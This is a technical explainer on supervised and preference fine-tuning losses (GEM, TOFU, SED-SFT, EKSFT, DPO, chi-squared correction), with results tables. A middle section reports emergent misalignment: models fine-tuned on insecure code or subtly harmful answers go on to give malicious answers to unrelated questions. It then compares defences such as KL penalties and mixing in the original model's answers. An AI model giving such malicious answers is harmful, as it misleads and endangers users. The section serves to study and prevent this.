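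### Why cross-entropy narrows a model

The usual supervised loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log π(y | x) over the training responses. It equals a constant plus KL(data || policy), so the policy that minimizes it matches the distribution of the training data. If 70% of the responses to a prompt use one method and 30% use another, the optimal policy uses the two methods in the same proportions.

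But a small, curated dataset often has only one response per prompt, so the optimal policy writes that response every time. A model that sees many prompts once or twice can't memorise all the responses, so it averages over similar prompts, and its responses may be suitably varied. A model that makes many passes over a few thousand examples can memorise them. This is one reason why supervised training can leave a model either too narrow or too varied.

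Each update raises the softmax score of the training token by 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score by that token's probability. Suppose the training token has probability 0.5, a good alternative has 0.3 and a bad one has 0.2. The scores then change in the proportions +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The good alternative loses more than the bad one, because the data don't show which other tokens would have been acceptable.

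The updates are also largest where the model is uncertain, as Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*. The update to a training token's score (logit) is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it is 90 times larger at a probability of 0.1 than at 0.99. Uncertain positions include those where a solution could continue in several good ways, so cross-entropy acts most strongly on the choices that make responses differ.

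### Losses that preserve entropy

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) treats a loss of variety as a sign of lost knowledge and proposes a loss called GEM to prevent both. Let s be the policy's next-token distribution raised to the power 1/b and normalised, with b between 0 and 1. This makes s more peaked than π. The GEM loss for training token y is

−log π(y) + Σ s(v) log π(v), summed over all tokens v

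where the program treats s as fixed when it differentiates.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) prove in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this has the same gradient as cross-entropy computed on s and multiplied by b. In the update rule above, s replaces π. With b = 0.7, a training token with probability 0.9 under π and one alternative has probability 0.96 under s, so its score rises by 0.04 instead of 0.10. If the data are split (0.9, 0.1), training stops when s matches them, which leaves the policy at (0.82, 0.18). With only one training response, GEM still drives the policy towards certainty, but more slowly.

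GEM's exact optimum is therefore the cross-entropy optimum sampled at a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that real training stops well before the optimum, so the two models differ in practice. A cross-entropy model sampled at temperature 1/b would be a good control for any gain from GEM.

A May 2026 study compared several losses. Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability, so that tokens the model already predicts well count less. The study's own loss, TOFU, applies a similar weighting to GEM's gradient. Another loss, λ-PR, ignores well-predicted tokens. The table averages the results for three models that had previously received only pretraining, each fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset. Overlap is Self-BLEU, which measures shared word sequences among responses to one prompt,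 so lower scores mean more varied responses. A language-model judge scored quality from 0 to 5.

| Loss | Stories, overlap | Stories, quality | Short instructions, overlap | Short instructions, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.0 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.6 | 4.4 | 41.8 | 4.1 |
| Focal | 15.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.5 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| TOFU | 11.8 | 4.3 | 19.5 | 3.9 |
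| λ-PR | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Fine-tuning with cross-entropy doubled the overlap between responses, measured by Self-BLEU, on stories and more than tripled it on instructions. TOFU removed most of that increase but reduced quality slightly, while λ-PR produced varied but poor text. Self-BLEU compares only wording, but TOFU also scored highest on NoveltyBench, which counts responses that differ in meaning.

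The results for mathematics are less favourable. The researchers fine-tuned three mathematics models and measured pass@k, which they call coverage. On GSM8K, average coverage was 79% with cross-entropy, 74% with GEM and 83% with TOFU, while average single-attempt success rates were 54%, 56% and 49%, respectively. GEM thus raised single-attempt success but lowered coverage, the opposite of what extra variety should do. The paper describes TOFU's success rates as stagnant or slightly lower, but for one model the rate on GSM8K fell from 60% to 47%.

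### Choosing which tokens to regularize

Many positions in a mathematical solution have only one sensible token, and more randomness there causes errors. So *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) adds a penalty of (p − ½)² to the loss only at positions where the two most likely tokens have a low combined probability. At the best setting, these are about 30% of all positions.

The penalty slows the rise of the training token's probability, p, as it nears 1, but doesn't stop it. When p is 0.9, the penalty cuts the upward push on the token by 72%, but the push reaches zero only at p = 1. When p is below 0.5, training with the penalty raises p faster than cross-entropy alone does.

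The researchers fine-tuned two models on 20,000 examples and then trained them with GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on eight math test sets. DFT is a loss that gives more weight to tokens the model is already confident about.

| Loss | Overlap, Llama 3B | Llama 3B, before RL | Llama 3B, after RL | Qwen 7B, before RL | Qwen 7B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.1 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 56.0 |
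| GEM | 38.5 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 40.9 | 55.5 |
| DFT | 51.3 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| SED-SFT | 35.6 | 22.0 | 37.7 | 42.3 | 57.2 |

DFT gave the best accuracy before reinforcement learning and the worst afterwards, so accuracy right after supervised training isn't a reliable guide to choosing a loss when reinforcement learning will follow. Variety alone doesn't predict the final result, since GEM produced more varied responses than cross-entropy but had lower accuracy after reinforcement learning. SED-SFT's two-point lead over cross-entropy on Llama shrank to less than 0.1 points when the researchers penalised 50% or 20% of positions instead of 30%.

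Liu and colleagues go further with EKSFT, which drops the cross-entropy loss on uncertain tokens. It ranks the tokens in a batch by entropy and by KL divergence from the original model, takes the top 20% on each list, and applies a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to them instead. The two terms have equal weights, so their optimum is the original model's distribution raised to the power ½.

This design allows a comparison of selective and ordinary terms. The next table shows results averaged over four sets of competition problems, after supervised training on 3,000 solutions.

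| Training | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | Qwen3-4B, pass@32 | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 41.0 | 63.3 | 39.1 | 70.4 |
| KL and entropy terms on every token | 39.2 | 63.6 | 40.5 | 66.2 |
| Dropped tokens, no extra terms | 39.4 | 62.5 | 41.3 | 67.0 |
| EKSFT | 41.7 | 68.4 | 43.1 | 71.8 |

Adding KL and entropy terms on every token did not consistently help, and neither did dropping tokens without adding the terms. Only the combination of dropping tokens and adding the terms beat cross-entropy on all four measures. After reinforcement learning on another 43,000 problems, the combination led cross-entropy by 5.6 points in pass@32 for both models. Three of the test sets have only 30 problems, so each problem accounts for 3.3 points of the score on those sets.

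### What a KL term does to the supervised optimum

The effect of a KL term with weight λ can be worked out for a single token. With a forward KL, the optimum is a mixture:

π = (data + λ × reference) / (1 + λ)

In the three-token example with λ = 1, a forward KL gives the training token 75%, the good alternative 15% and the bad one 10%, while a reverse KL gives the training token 78%. In both cases the two alternatives keep their original ratio of 3 to 2, which cross-entropy alone would have reduced. At λ = 0.1, the training token gets 95% with a forward KL and more than 99.99% with a reverse KL, so a weak reverse-KL term leaves almost no variety at the optimum.

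A developer can also add the forward KL by training on responses that the original model wrote, much as DPH-RL does with its stored answers. These examples have no average effect on the policy while it still matches the original model, but they pull it back once it drifts. The prompts can come from anywhere, so this method can protect behaviour that the new training data don't cover.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

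Such protection matters because training on a narrow task can change a model's general behaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in other settings, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models.

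Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested ways to prevent this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. One defence was a KL term with λ = 0.1, computed on the harmful training examples. Another penalised changes in the model's internal activations. Three others mixed in 5% harmless examples on general subjects, with answers taken from an existing dataset, from a selection of that dataset, or from the original model. The selection favoured answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did.

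The table shows averages over the four datasets. The first two columns give the percentages of misaligned and incoherent answers to general questions. The last column gives the percentage of misaligned answers on the trained subject, which shows how much of the narrow task the model learned.

| Defence | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Misaligned, trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
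| KL on training examples | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Penalty on activations | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Existing answers | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected answers | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| Original model's answers | 1.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 |

The KL term removed more than 90% of the general misalignment, but also almost half of what the model had learned about the trained subject. It can't target only the general misalignment because it acts on the same examples as the training. Using the original model's own answers to general prompts reduced general misalignment almost as much while preserving what the model had learned about the trained subject. In the 32-billion-parameter version, general misalignment fell from 30% to 5% with these answers and to 3% with the KL term. On the trained subject, the misaligned share fell from 44% to 43% with these answers and to 19% with the KL term.

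The cost of the KL term on harmless tasks varied widely:

- On arithmetic with redefined symbols, such as a plus sign that means multiplication, ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy. With the KL term, the model scored 0% to 1%, the same as before training.
- On questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer at all, the KL term raised accuracy from 42% to 45%.
- In reinforcement learning on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 91% without a penalty, 88% at β = 0.1, 78% at β = 0.3 and 61% at β = 1. The untrained model scored 66%.

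Kaczér and colleagues conclude that the KL term stops the model from learning tasks that differ greatly from its earlier behaviour, but the objective as they write it doesn't explain a complete failure. Even if the original model gave the right symbol a probability of only 1 in 10,000, the optimum at λ = 0.1 would give it about 90% with either direction of KL. The failure may come from how the program scaled the KL term, or from training for only one pass over the data. The Faroese result also shows that a low starting score alone doesn't make the penalty harmful.

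A KL term may also only delay the problem. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo, Turner and others suppressed emergent misalignment with KL regularization, but that it returned after a little further training without the penalty. Soligo and her co-authors explain this return by saying that a model needs smaller weight changes to become harmful in general than to become harmful on one subject only. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and produced better general behaviour. This is consistent with the idea that ordinary training drifts towards the general solution unless something penalises it.

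The effect can be sensitive to details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once. With lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. The results for the defences in the table come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

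### The KL penalty inside DPO

DPO starts from the target distribution π* of the KL-penalised objective. Solving its formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β log (π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The preference model depends only on the difference r(y_w) − r(y_l), so the two β log Z terms cancel and there is no need to compute Z. The DPO loss is the negative log probability of the observed choice under this model, with the policy being trained in place of π*. Given unlimited comparisons of all possible responses and a policy able to represent the target, the policy that minimizes this loss is exactly π*.

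With limited data, β loses much of its control over how far the model moves from its starting point. Let the margin be the rise in log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) since the start of training. If many labellers compare a pair and 88% prefer y_w, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.1. But most datasets contain each pair only once, so the observed preference is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. A larger β makes the loss flatten out at a smaller margin, so it limits the movement only if training stops early enough.

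The loss also doesn't depend on the probabilities of responses outside the dataset. Suppose the reference model gives each response in a pair a probability of 0.2. One policy moves them to 0.396 and 0.00396, and another moves them to 0.02 and 0.0002. Both have a margin of log 100 and so the same loss, but the second policy writes something else 98% of the time. That could be a sensible answer or a string the reference model would never produce. In reinforcement learning, the policy would sample that string and the KL term would penalize it. DPO never samples from the policy, so its loss doesn't penalize the string.

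For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β. They then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weaker penalties (smaller β), the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well.

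The study also tested IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that is minimized at a margin of 1/β. Because this margin is finite even for a pair labelled once, β should control IPO more reliably. IPO did reach lower KL divergences at the same β, and its performance declined less. The largest model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO, but the 1-billion-parameter model's performance declined almost immediately under all three losses tested.

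The probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO, even when training is working. Developers usually train the reference model on those responses first, so their average log-ratio is roughly −KL(reference || policy), which can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In the experiments, win rates improved as the probability began to fall and declined as it fell further.

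### The chi-squared correction

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL divergence does not measure how unreliable a learned reward becomes away from the reference model's usual responses. For a policy π, define the coverage coefficient

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y)

C(π) is the average, over the policy's responses, of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is 1 when the two models are equal. The reward's mean absolute error under the policy is at most √(C(π) × mean squared error under the reference model). A small KL divergence does not limit this error in the same way. If a policy raises the probability of a response from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but C(π) is about 101, so the mean absolute error can be about ten times the root mean squared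 error under the reference model.

The chi-squared divergence is (C − 1)/2, which is 50 in this example. Huang and colleagues penalise the sum of this divergence and the KL divergence. If z is π(y)/π_ref(y), the reward at the optimum equals β(z + log z) plus a constant, which cancels when two responses are compared, just as β log Z does in DPO. Their method, χPO, is therefore DPO with z + log z in place of log z, plus a limit on the size of the margin. The KL term is necessary because a chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to zero, where the formula for the reward fails.

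They prove that, with a suitable β, χPO falls short of any chosen comparison policy π′ by at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C(π′) log(N/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, R the range of the true reward, V a limit on the rewards implied by the candidate policies, N the number of those policies, and δ the accepted chance of failure. The important term is C(π′). If the data cover a good policy well, χPO will do nearly as well as that policy, even if the data cover other policies poorly. Known guarantees for DPO depend on the policy that the data cover worst. Adding a supervised loss to DPO, a common remedy, does not fix this in general.

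The guarantee assumes that the comparisons follow the logistic preference model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and that the model can represent the optimum. The factor e^(2R) is large when the reward range is wide, reaching about 22,000 when R is 5. The best β also depends on C(π′), which is not known in advance. The researchers prove that such a guarantee is impossible for preferences that no single reward can explain.

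The correction addresses average reward and does little for variety. Responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, as they do under KL. If two equally likely responses have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 at β = 0.01, the KL target favours the better one by 22,000 to 1, and the corrected target still favours it by about 3,000 to 1. The correction mainly limits the probability of rare responses, including good ones. At β = 0.1, on a problem the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts, the KL target is correct 96% of the time and the corrected target only 0.9%.
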